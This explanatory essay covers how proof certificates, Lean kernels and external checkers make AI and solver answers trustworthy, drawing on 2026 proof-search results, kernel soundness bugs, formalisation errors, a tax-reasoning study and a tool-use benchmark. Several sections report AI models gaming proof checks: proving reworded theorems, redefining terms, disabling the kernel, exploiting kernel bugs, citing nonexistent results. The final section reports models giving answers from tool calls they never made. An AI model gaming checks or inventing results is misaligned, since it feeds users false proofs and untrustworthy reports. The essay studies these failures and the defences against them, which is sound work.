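The minimum length of a certificate depends on which steps the format allows. The pigeonhole formulas, which require exponentially long resolution proofs, have fairly short proofs in DRAT. Heule and colleagues note that DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, which can introduce new variables as abbreviations. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that extended resolution has short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas.

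Better formats probably can't make every certificate short. In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that if some format gave every unsatisfiable formula a certificate whose length was polynomial in the formula's size, and which could be checked in polynomial time, then NP and coNP would be the same class. NP contains the problems with short certificates for "yes" answers, and coNP contains those with short certificates for "no" answers. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ. If they do, every format that can be checked in polynomial time has formulas whose shortest certificates grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's size.

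### Free search and a small kernel

Proof assistants use the same division of labour for mathematics in general. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the search for it can use any method.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, illustrates this with a proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1, so the proof has to supply k. The kernel accepts k = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It doesn't matter whether the number came from careful reasoning or a guess. Lean also has several independently written kernels, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one.

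A model rewarded for accepted proofs may get around the kernel by proving a slightly different theorem, redefining a word in the statement, or using an option that switches the kernel off. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator, a program that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in a separate environment.

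#### Proofs of open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on research problems. In their system, AlphaProof Nexus, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs in Lean and revised them using Lean's error messages. The full version also ranked partial proofs, built on the most promising ones, and could pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover.

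It solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A basic version that only alternated between writing and checking later solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

The failed attempts show why the kernel is useful. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the problem. Sometimes it relied on "established results" that didn't exist. A referee could easily miss either fault in an ordinary written proof. In Lean, each gap has to contain the placeholder `sorry`, and a proof containing `sorry` doesn't count.

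A kernel check doesn't establish whether a result is important or whether the formal statement matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine Erdős results came from seven numbered problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. The others were parts or variants, or depended on how the question is read.

General-purpose models with simple tools have since done better. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the same 492 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom built their own test from 68 Erdős conjectures, chosen for their difficulty and interest. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none.

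| Test | Problems | Resolved | Spending limit per problem | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | none stated | a few hundred dollars |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS | 492 | 44 | none stated | about $10 |
| Adamczewski, OEIS | 492 | 147 | $50 | about $10 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, selected Erdős conjectures | 68 | 2 | $300 | $218 and $247 |

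The last column leaves out failed attempts. If every failed attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 reached the $50 limit, the total was about $127 per resolved conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of resolving one of the selected Erdős conjectures at roughly $10,000. Nearly all the money goes to search rather than checking.

Some prominent results now come with formal proofs. OpenAI supplied Lean certificates for all ten solutions to open problems that it announced in August 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

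### Planning with a model and a verifier

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose a similar design for planning, which they call LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, and separate programs called critics examine it. Some critics enforce strict requirements. For example, VAL checks that every action is possible, and another critic might compare the price of a trip with the traveller's budget. Others assess style or preference, and these can be language models.

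If a strict critic rejects the plan, the system sends the model feedback and asks for another attempt. The feedback may be only a notice that the plan failed, or it may include one fault, all the faults, or a suggested repair. The loop ends when every strict critic accepts a plan or the system runs out of attempts.

The design grew out of the poor results of GPT-4-era models, and the paper's claim that language models can't plan is out of date now that Gemini matches strong planners. But the reasoning behind the design doesn't depend on the model's skill. If the critics are sound, the system is sound, because it returns only plans they accept. Its completeness does depend on the model, because the critics can't accept a plan the model never proposes.

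In early tests with feedback from the verifier VAL, the system solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Even then, every plan it returned was correct for the stated rules, because VAL rejected incorrect plans and the system returned nothing if none passed. Having the model criticise its own work was less successful. In graph colouring, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct solutions and went on to return wrong ones.

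### Keeping the checker without the solver

These checkers work the same way whether or not a conventional solver produced the certificate. A language model can write a Lean proof, and a network like Percepta's could run a SAT solver and write out the LRAT lines. If an external checker accepts the result, the user has the same assurance as if an external solver had produced it. Checkability is therefore a stronger reason to keep an external checker than to keep an external solver.

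The checker should stay outside the network. If the network did the checking, the user would have to trust its weights, unless someone had proved that they carry out the check correctly. A network can still help to build the checker. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. People reviewed only the specifications, and established tools confirmed the proofs.

For simple arithmetic, separating the checker from the solver makes little difference. Casting out nines, a partial check on multiplication, repeatedly sums each number's digits until one digit is left. For 127 × 82, both factors reduce to 1, so the product should too. GPT-5.2's wrong answer, 10,314, reduces to 9 and fails, but 10,144, which has the right digits in the wrong order, would pass. The best checker here is a calculator, which is itself a solver, because it needs very little computation and catches every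 error.

#### Routine proofs of impossibility

Conventional solvers can write certificates as a by-product of their search. Philipp's agents added this feature to clingo, a solver for a rule-based language, which increased solving time by about 16%. Both of the project's checkers accepted 15,662 of the resulting proofs. Another tool in the project certified all 3,726 logical queries that came up when a verification program checked 20 pieces of software. Such queries arise automatically and in large numbers, and few need insight.

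A language model would have to write the same certificates token by token. If a token holds three characters, the 175-terabyte version of the Pythagorean proof would take about 58 trillion tokens. Generating them would cost about $580 million at $10 per million tokens, and would use 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 0.92 joules per token. The solver's 508 days of processor time used about 120 kilowatt-hours, if each core drew 10 watts.

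A model could do better than a solver where it finds a much shorter argument, as it can for the pigeonhole formulas. But users don't have to choose between the two in advance, because the same checker can accept a proof from either.

#### Completeness

A complete SAT solver with enough time and memory will either find a solution or prove that none exists. A model that proposes candidates can stop without showing whether a solution exists. GPT-6 Astra's 66 unsuccessful attempts at Erdős conjectures reached their spending limits without showing whether those conjectures are true, false or just too difficult.

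A solver can run out of time too, so its advantage is greatest on problems small enough for it to finish. Someone who asks whether any sequence of commands can open a safety valve at the wrong moment needs proof that none can, and a thousand failed attempts to find such a sequence would not prove it.

#### Answers without short certificates

Some answers have no known short certificate. For example, a scheduler may want to know how many timetables satisfy a set of rules. Showing a thousand valid timetables proves that at least a thousand exist, but not that there are no others. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms but acknowledge that many problems have no known certifying algorithm.

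Without a certificate, the user has to rely on whatever computed the answer, and the best substitute is a proof that the program itself is correct. McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can supply a weak certificate, though the construction is artificial. The need for such a proof favours conventional solvers, because they are explicit algorithms that people can reason about. Trained weights rarely come with a proof of correctness, though Mohsenvand's arithmetic model does.

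## Faults in the solvers and checkers themselves

A proof that an algorithm is correct does not rule out a typing error in the program that implements it or a defect in the chip that runs the program. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. External solvers have error rates near zero rather than exactly zero because every part of that base can fail.

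### From the solver down to the chip

Suppose an engineer uses a solver to check whether any commands can open a safety valve at the wrong moment, and the solver returns "unsat". Without a certificate, the engineer has to trust the solver's code, which its programmers wrote mainly for speed.

With a certificate, the engineer relies on the checker instead of the solver, and the checker is a much smaller program. Philipp's AI agents proved their checker correct, but the proof covers only the source code. The checker still depends on a compiler to translate that code into machine instructions and on a runtime, the supporting code that manages its memory.

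Faults do occur in these lower layers. Ten AI agents built a version of the compression program zlib in Lean and proved it correct. Kiran Gopinathan describes on kirancodes.me how he tested it with 105 million runs. He found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one in Lean's runtime and another in an unverified part of the program.

The answer also depends on the processor beneath the compiler and runtime, and on the problem statement. If the formula leaves out one of the valve's commands, the answer can be wrong for the real valve even if every program works perfectly.

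The strictest procedure in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, builds the proof in an isolated environment and exports it. The program Comparator then passes it to Lean's official kernel, to an independent checker called nanoda, or to both. This procedure still relies on five assumptions: Lean's logic is sound, Comparator works correctly, the isolation holds, the checkers do not all fail on the same proof, and the theorem is stated correctly.

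### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

Researchers have found many faults in SMT solvers by random testing. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, took existing formulas and replaced operators with others of the same type, such as "less than" with "at least". They gave each new formula to two solvers, Z3 and CVC4. If one returned "sat" and the other "unsat", at least one was wrong.

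Solver developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs from 1,092 reports made in one year. Many were crashes, which users notice, but 184 were soundness bugs, in which the solver returned a wrong verdict. Z3's users have also reported wrong answers from their own work since its release in 2007.

These counts are hard to turn into an error rate because the risk depends on the problems a user sends. Someone who solves the same kind of scheduling problem every day may never hit any of the 184 bugs, but a user may get wrong answers constantly if their problems need a faulty rule. Running the solver three times and taking a vote, as Meyerson and colleagues did with a language model, would repeat the mistake, because a solver normally takes the same steps on the same input. A different solver might not repeat it, and checking a certificate would expose it.

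### Wrong answers from hardware

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistent results in his work on prime numbers to Intel's new Pentium processor. The chip used a table to find the digits of a quotient, and five of the table's entries were missing. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, and that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that spreadsheet users would see an error once in 24 days on the same chip, because it made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

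Chip makers then began to prove their arithmetic correct. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used the proof assistant ACL2 to verify the division program of AMD's K5 processor. In 2009, Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal verification had become the main check on the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions.

A correct design can still produce a defective chip. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) describes processor cores in Google's data centres that silently miscalculate, roughly a few for every several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) traces missing files at Facebook to a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.

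Hardware faults are a reason to check an important certificate on a second machine, which usually doesn't require repeating the search. Moving the work into a neural network wouldn't help, because the network runs on similar hardware and needs far more operations per answer.

### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean, 2026

If a single soundness bug in a proof assistant lets the kernel accept a contradiction, the assistant can be used to "prove" any statement and its negation, because every statement follows logically from a contradiction.

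In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with guidance from experts, found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, although the kernel contained at least one at the time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers a bug that became known in August and lists Lean 4.28.0 among the affected versions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) dates that version to February 17, before the search.

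#### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on July 22, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this bug. Such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

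The second bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a simple procedure: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Collatz conjectured that repeating this always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. The question has been open for nearly a century, and Kumar's proof did not settle it, because it relied on a missing type check in the kernel. (Type checks confirm that each part of a proof is the kind of object it claims to be.)

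According to the developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction on July 28 and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected, so the March search had missed this bug as well.

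A week-old version of the checker nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because of a bug unrelated to the kernel's. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug only a week before the report about Lean. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the code from the official version.

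#### August and September

The July bugs led to a much closer search for others. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could also get past Comparator if the user ran it without an external checker.

OpenAI then reported three more ways to derive a contradiction, all found with its internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in the runtime and worked only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds that Lean's Linux releases had been using an old version of an arithmetic library with known bugs that could also cause wrong results in rare cases.

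The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in another layer while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean's compiled code for one operation on text gave different results from the operation's logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this mismatch to "prove" the theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Szeider's system for streaming certificates into Lean also relies on compiled code, so a similar mismatch is a risk to take seriously there.

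| Fixed in | Faulty part | Who found it | What still caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1 | Kernel | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| Lean 4.32.2 | Kernel | Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Lean 4.33.1 | Kernel, test for propositions | OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Lean 4.33.1 | Kernel, stored comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
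| Lean 4.33.1 | Runtime | OpenAI's internal models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
| Lean 4.34.0 | Compiled text operation | Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6 | The list of axioms |

Other proof assistants have similar histories. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes that people have found soundness bugs in it too, and that for all he knows a monstrous new one will appear tomorrow. Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs going back to version 8.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail*, a US government record from August 2026, classifies one Rocq soundness bug as a medium-severity security vulnerability. Rocq's own audit command reported that the false proof in that case depended on no assumptions.

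### When a capable model looks for the fault

Only deliberately constructed input triggers the three bugs that OpenAI reported. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people who check only their own code. For a mathematician working alone, the kernel was therefore about as reliable in August as it had seemed in January.

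The kernel's record under honest use is a poor guide to its reliability on proofs from an AI system. A search for any input that the kernel accepts can begin by finding a fault that ordinary work would trigger once in a thousand years. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases like the Collatz one and has commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

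A proof can be deceptive without anyone intending it. Developers often train models by rewarding accepted proofs, and a false proof that the kernel accepts earns the same reward as a real one. The manual therefore classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, along with code written to trick the user.

Hard problems make this worse because valid proofs of them are rare. As an invented example, suppose a system attempts 1,000 open conjectures, proves 10 of them correctly, and gets the kernel to accept invalid proofs for 1% of the other 990. The kernel then accepts about 20 proofs, half of them invalid. If a second checker catches nine in ten of the invalid proofs, about one in 11 of the remaining proofs is still invalid. A low failure rate per attempt therefore doesn't guarantee a low failure rate among accepted proofs.

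The Collatz disproof also drew attention because it would have been sensational if true. Experts examined it at once and found the flaw in three days. A false proof that a valve controller is safe might not get that scrutiny, because it would confirm what everyone hoped.

### Defences and repairs

Running several independent checkers is probably the best defence available, because an attacker then needs a usable fault in each. The protection is weaker than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, since an attacker chooses the input to suit the faults. Checkers can also share faults. Lean4lean inherited one by copying, and nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel in one of the August cases. Still, the Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs, and updating nanoda was enough to stop it.

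Public tests help developers of different checkers learn from each other's mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 97 invalid proofs and 36 checker entries, some of them variants of the same program. The entries were written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. The official Lean 4.35.0 rejected all 97 invalid proofs, as did 14 other entries. Some of the remaining entries accepted invalid proofs, and others crashed or declined some of the tests. The tests cover only known kinds of fault, so a checker with a perfect score may still be faulty. In July, nobody had a test for the missing type check.

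Proofs about the checker can cover inputs nobody has thought to test. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of a Lean kernel correct, and the work exposed one soundness bug. The proof is incomplete, and even a finished proof would depend on the compiler and the chip working correctly.

#### How quickly people can fix a bug

Lean's developers were fast in both cases with published times. They wrote the fix for the Collatz bug in an hour. Trail of Bits got a fix for the memory fault behind its "proof" within about three hours, though the mismatch itself took five days to fix.

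Rocq's record is more mixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a soundness bug that had no fix available when the entry appeared. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) links it to a package update that the Linux distribution Fedora submitted on October 3. VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* covers another bug that the project lists as unfixed, although Rocq's separate checker rejects the resulting file.

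Repairs can also be incomplete, and they protect only people who install them. After Lean's developers corrected the kernel's test for propositions, they found a copy of the old code in another file and had to correct that too.

Once users have installed the corrected checker, they can recheck their old proofs. This takes little time even for very large collections. In the Arena's measurements, the official checker needs about 34 minutes of processor time for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest checker needs 63 seconds. Any proof that depended on the fault fails the new check, and valid proofs normally pass.

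#### Repairing a trained network

When GPT-5.2 gets 127 × 82 wrong, its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can train the model on more multiplications, but this changes weights that it also uses for other work. The training may correct this product but break another that used to be right, and testing a sample of products would probably miss the new error if it is rare enough. Even with more training, the model may not become close to exact. Sah's fine-tuned models still got many six-digit problems wrong.

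A Lean bug, by contrast, has a specific cause that people outside the project can find, explain and test for. Lean's developers can fix it for everyone in one release and keep the false proof that revealed it as a permanent test.

Repairing a network with calculated weights is much more like repairing an ordinary program. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repaired their calendar network by correcting one constant. Mohsenvand's network was trained, but he can repeat the complete check after any change. Repair is hard when nobody knows which procedure the weights carry out and there are too many inputs to test, as is usually the case with arithmetic that a chatbot has learned from text.

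## Translating a question into a solver's language

In the ages puzzle about Alice and Bob, Alice will in 10 years be twice as old as Bob is now, so a + 10 = 2b. A hasty reader might take this to mean twice as old as Bob will be then, and write a + 10 = 2(b + 10). No whole numbers satisfy both this equation and the puzzle's second one, so the solver returns "unsat". That verdict is correct for the equations the solver received, and a checker would accept a certificate for it, even though the original puzzle has a solution.

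The main objection to the reliability argument is that a solver is exact only about the problem it receives, and someone has to translate the question into the solver's language first, a step called formalisation. If a language model does the translating and misreads the question, the solver returns an exact answer to the wrong question.

### A bound with three terms

For a solver to help, the model has to translate the question correctly, the solver has to solve it, and the model has to use the result properly. A wrong answer requires at least one of these to fail. The chance that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

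P(wrong) ≤ P(mistranslated) + P(solver wrong) + P(result misused)

The bound holds even if the failures are correlated. Mohsenvand proves a version of it for answers that depend on a chain of calls.

He also trained a chat version of his arithmetic model to write a short program for the grid whenever a reply needs exact computation. On new problems, it wrote the right computation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems, so it mistranslated about 7% of the word problems. If the solver is perfect and the model always uses the result properly, the bound is 7% + 0 + 0 = 7%. A solver that fails once in 10,000 problems raises it to 7.01%.

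The actual error rate may be a little lower, because a mistranslation sometimes gives the right answer by luck (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4). Replacing a very good solver with a perfect one would lower the bound by only 0.01 percentage points, whereas halving the translation errors would lower it by 3.5. If an analysis depends on ten such word problems and the errors are independent, all ten translations are right only 48% of the time.

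Moving the computation into the network doesn't remove the first term. Percepta's interpreter and Mohsenvand's grid both need a formal program, so they are subject to the same misreadings. A conventional solver's near-zero error rate applies to the whole task only when the problem is already formal, as with a spreadsheet formula or a chip design.

Accuracy can fall even when the arithmetic is exact. Of 1,069 school word problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development, the chat version called the grid for 619 and solved 327 of those. The original model, without the grid, solved 368 of the same 619. Mohsenvand attributes the loss to weaker multi-step reasoning after the extra training.

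### Formal statements that look right

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, explains that this version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

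Lean accepts the statement because it is grammatical. Nobody can prove it, so anyone who tried would probably discover the mistake. But a system told to either prove or disprove the statement could disprove it, and the kernel would correctly accept that proof.

Statements that are too weak are harder to catch because they can still be proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If a model writes "at least 1" instead, the theorem is narrower but still true, and the kernel accepts its proof.

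Lean's default values can also change a statement's meaning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, define a number as the smallest with a certain property, but no number has that property. Lean's function for finding the smallest element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean then accepts a proof about 0 in place of a proof about the nonexistent number.

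Mickus and Petkevičius audited a campaign to find ways to multiply large numbers faster than the best established methods. The collaborative platform hosting it, Prove2Me, marked five of the campaign's ten projects as proved. Three of the five established the full claim, and the other two covered only particular constants or finite tables.

A formal statement can also be accurate but cover the wrong part of a paper. OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included 290 with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file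 could easily assume it does.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI settled a famous question about them by showing that a flow can break down. The flow constructed in *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that OpenAI posted a Lean proof together with the written one.

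Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the velocity in a region. The Lean bound also uses the velocity's rate of change in space, and its proof uses a different argument.

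In a small experiment, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that searches until Lean accepts a proof won't necessarily preserve the original argument, and it can't if that argument is wrong. The user might then conclude that Lean had confirmed the faulty proof.

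OpenAI proved the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows it to be correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Someone who just wants to know whether such flows exist needs only a faithful translation of the final statement. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative estimate, because the Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues identified supports only the weaker version.

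Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose an author defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the text if no such n exists, and for some families of equations no algorithm can decide in every case whether it does. The proof is sound, but it concerns a translator that must handle every possible text and always know when to refuse, which human translators can't do either. In practice a translator could flag the existence of n as an unproved assumption, and most questions people send to solvers don't contain such definitions.

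*Unit* (2026), which presents a proof checker, calls for a detailed written proof whose parts match those of the formal proof by name. Each notion has one definition, and each "by Lemma L" corresponds to a use of that lemma in the formal proof. The matching names show a reader which parts to compare, but they don't establish that the translation is faithful.

### Measured error rates

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced valid Lean for 198 of them. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of the 198 (27%) had a different meaning from the original.

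Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in valid output, but nearly half of the additional valid output failed the test for meaning. Revising a statement until Lean accepts it can therefore replace an error that Lean reports with one it doesn't detect. Wang and colleagues similarly found that small models mostly failed on logic puzzles by writing invalid formulas, while larger models wrote valid ones and most of their remaining errors were in the meaning.

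Zhang and colleagues also tested Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Three human reviewers judged 47 of its 59 translations faithful by majority vote. Of the other 12, six were not valid Lean and six were valid but wrong.

The newest models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. The judge rejected 54 valid outputs from the newest models, but a second review classified only 4 of them as real translation errors, about 1% of all the translations. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, and they checked only rejected translations. In earlier human audits, about 4% of accepted translations were also wrong. If that rate still applies, the newest models mistranslate nearly 5% of textbook statements.

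Large projects have had very different results. In spring 2026 Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, containing 45,000 Lean declarations. AI systems did most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta reported translating 56% of that book's target statements, but McCarthy could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. For *M2F* (2026), another system that translates whole textbooks, a human expert compared every theorem used as a proof target with its source, and none needed editing.

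AI judges can reduce this work but not yet replace it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that identifies which of a paper's results a Lean project covers. Mickus and Petkevičius cite its tests of two judges. Of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as formalised, 17.9% were marked wrongly because the Lean statement was weaker than the paper's. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake but recognised only 52.4% of the results that the project covered.

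#### Planning from ordinary language

Planners also need a formal description of the task. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write that description, revise it using error reports, and pass it to a conventional planner. With GPT-5.4, the success rate on a set of disguised delivery problems rose from 7.3% to 100%.

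Although the planner is sound, the same method did not measurably improve results on trip-planning problems, where the traveller spends a set number of days in each city and can take only direct flights. GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 98% either way. Another language model graded the plans against a reference answer. La Malfa and colleagues warn that this kind of grading is unreliable, so GPT-5.4's low scores may partly reflect grading errors.

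### Tax returns as logic programs

A tax calculation combines written rules with exact arithmetic, and mistakes cost money. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested models on 100 invented cases under nine sections of US tax law. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

The study compared three methods of calculating tax. In the first, the model worked out the tax itself. In the second, it translated both the law and the case into Prolog, and the Prolog engine did the calculation. In the third, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar solved cases as examples. If the program failed to run properly within 10 seconds, the system gave no answer.

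To estimate the cost of errors, the researchers counted any overpayment in full. An underpayment cost 20% of the shortfall if it exceeded both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due, and nothing otherwise. A refusal cost $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
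| o3, translates law and case | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, translates law and case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-4.1, translates case only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-5, translates case only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

Using Prolog raised o3's accuracy but reduced GPT-5's correct answers from 76 to 53. GPT-5 still became cheaper to use, because a refusal costs much less than a large error. A model that answers directly could also decline when unsure, but a program crash is a clear sign of failure that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

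The last two rows have almost the same counts but very different costs. In both, the five refusals account for $13.50 of the average. GPT-5's nine wrong answers cost about $25 each, while GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers cost about $2,900 each. A few large mistakes dominate these averages, so the estimates are rough. The 90% margin for GPT-4.1 is larger than the estimate.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and the hand-translated law. Gemini 3 Pro calculated the right tax in 81.25% of cases alone and 87.5% with Prolog. Since the correct programs solve every case, most of the remaining 12.5% must be errors in the model's translation. That is nearly twice the 7% in Mohsenvand's word problems.

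On questions that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, Gemini 3 Pro did better without Prolog (92% versus 80%). The model has to interpret the question either way, but with Prolog it also has to fit its interpretation into a fixed set of formal terms. For these questions, that extra step seems to cause more errors than the solver prevents.

The researchers also changed the numbers in the law and the cases, because newer models may have seen the originals in training. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 66% when it answered directly and from 83% to 77% when it used Prolog. A different tax rate makes the calculation unfamiliar but leaves most of the translation the same, which probably explains the smaller drop with Prolog.

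### Skipped calls and invented results

The third term of the bound covers failures outside the translation and the solver, such as when the model ignores the solver's result or reports a result without calling the solver.

Models can learn when to call an external tool. With four examples in its prompt, Mohsenvand's original model called the grid in 80.9% of the cases that needed it. Training raised this to 98.9% and reduced unnecessary calls from 2.9% of all calls to 0.6%.

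*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In some tasks the tool returned a value the model was unlikely to guess, so an answer with a different value showed the model had skipped the call or ignored the result. Other tasks needed no tool. The best model used its tools properly 86.33% of the time. Models with similar overall scores failed in different ways, and some called a tool whether or not they needed one.

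The surrounding software can also cause these failures. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 models and found that the share with invented tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Among the commercial models, 469 wrong runs contained no tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The software took the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the user saw the result the model had predicted. One Qwen model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a standard calling format.

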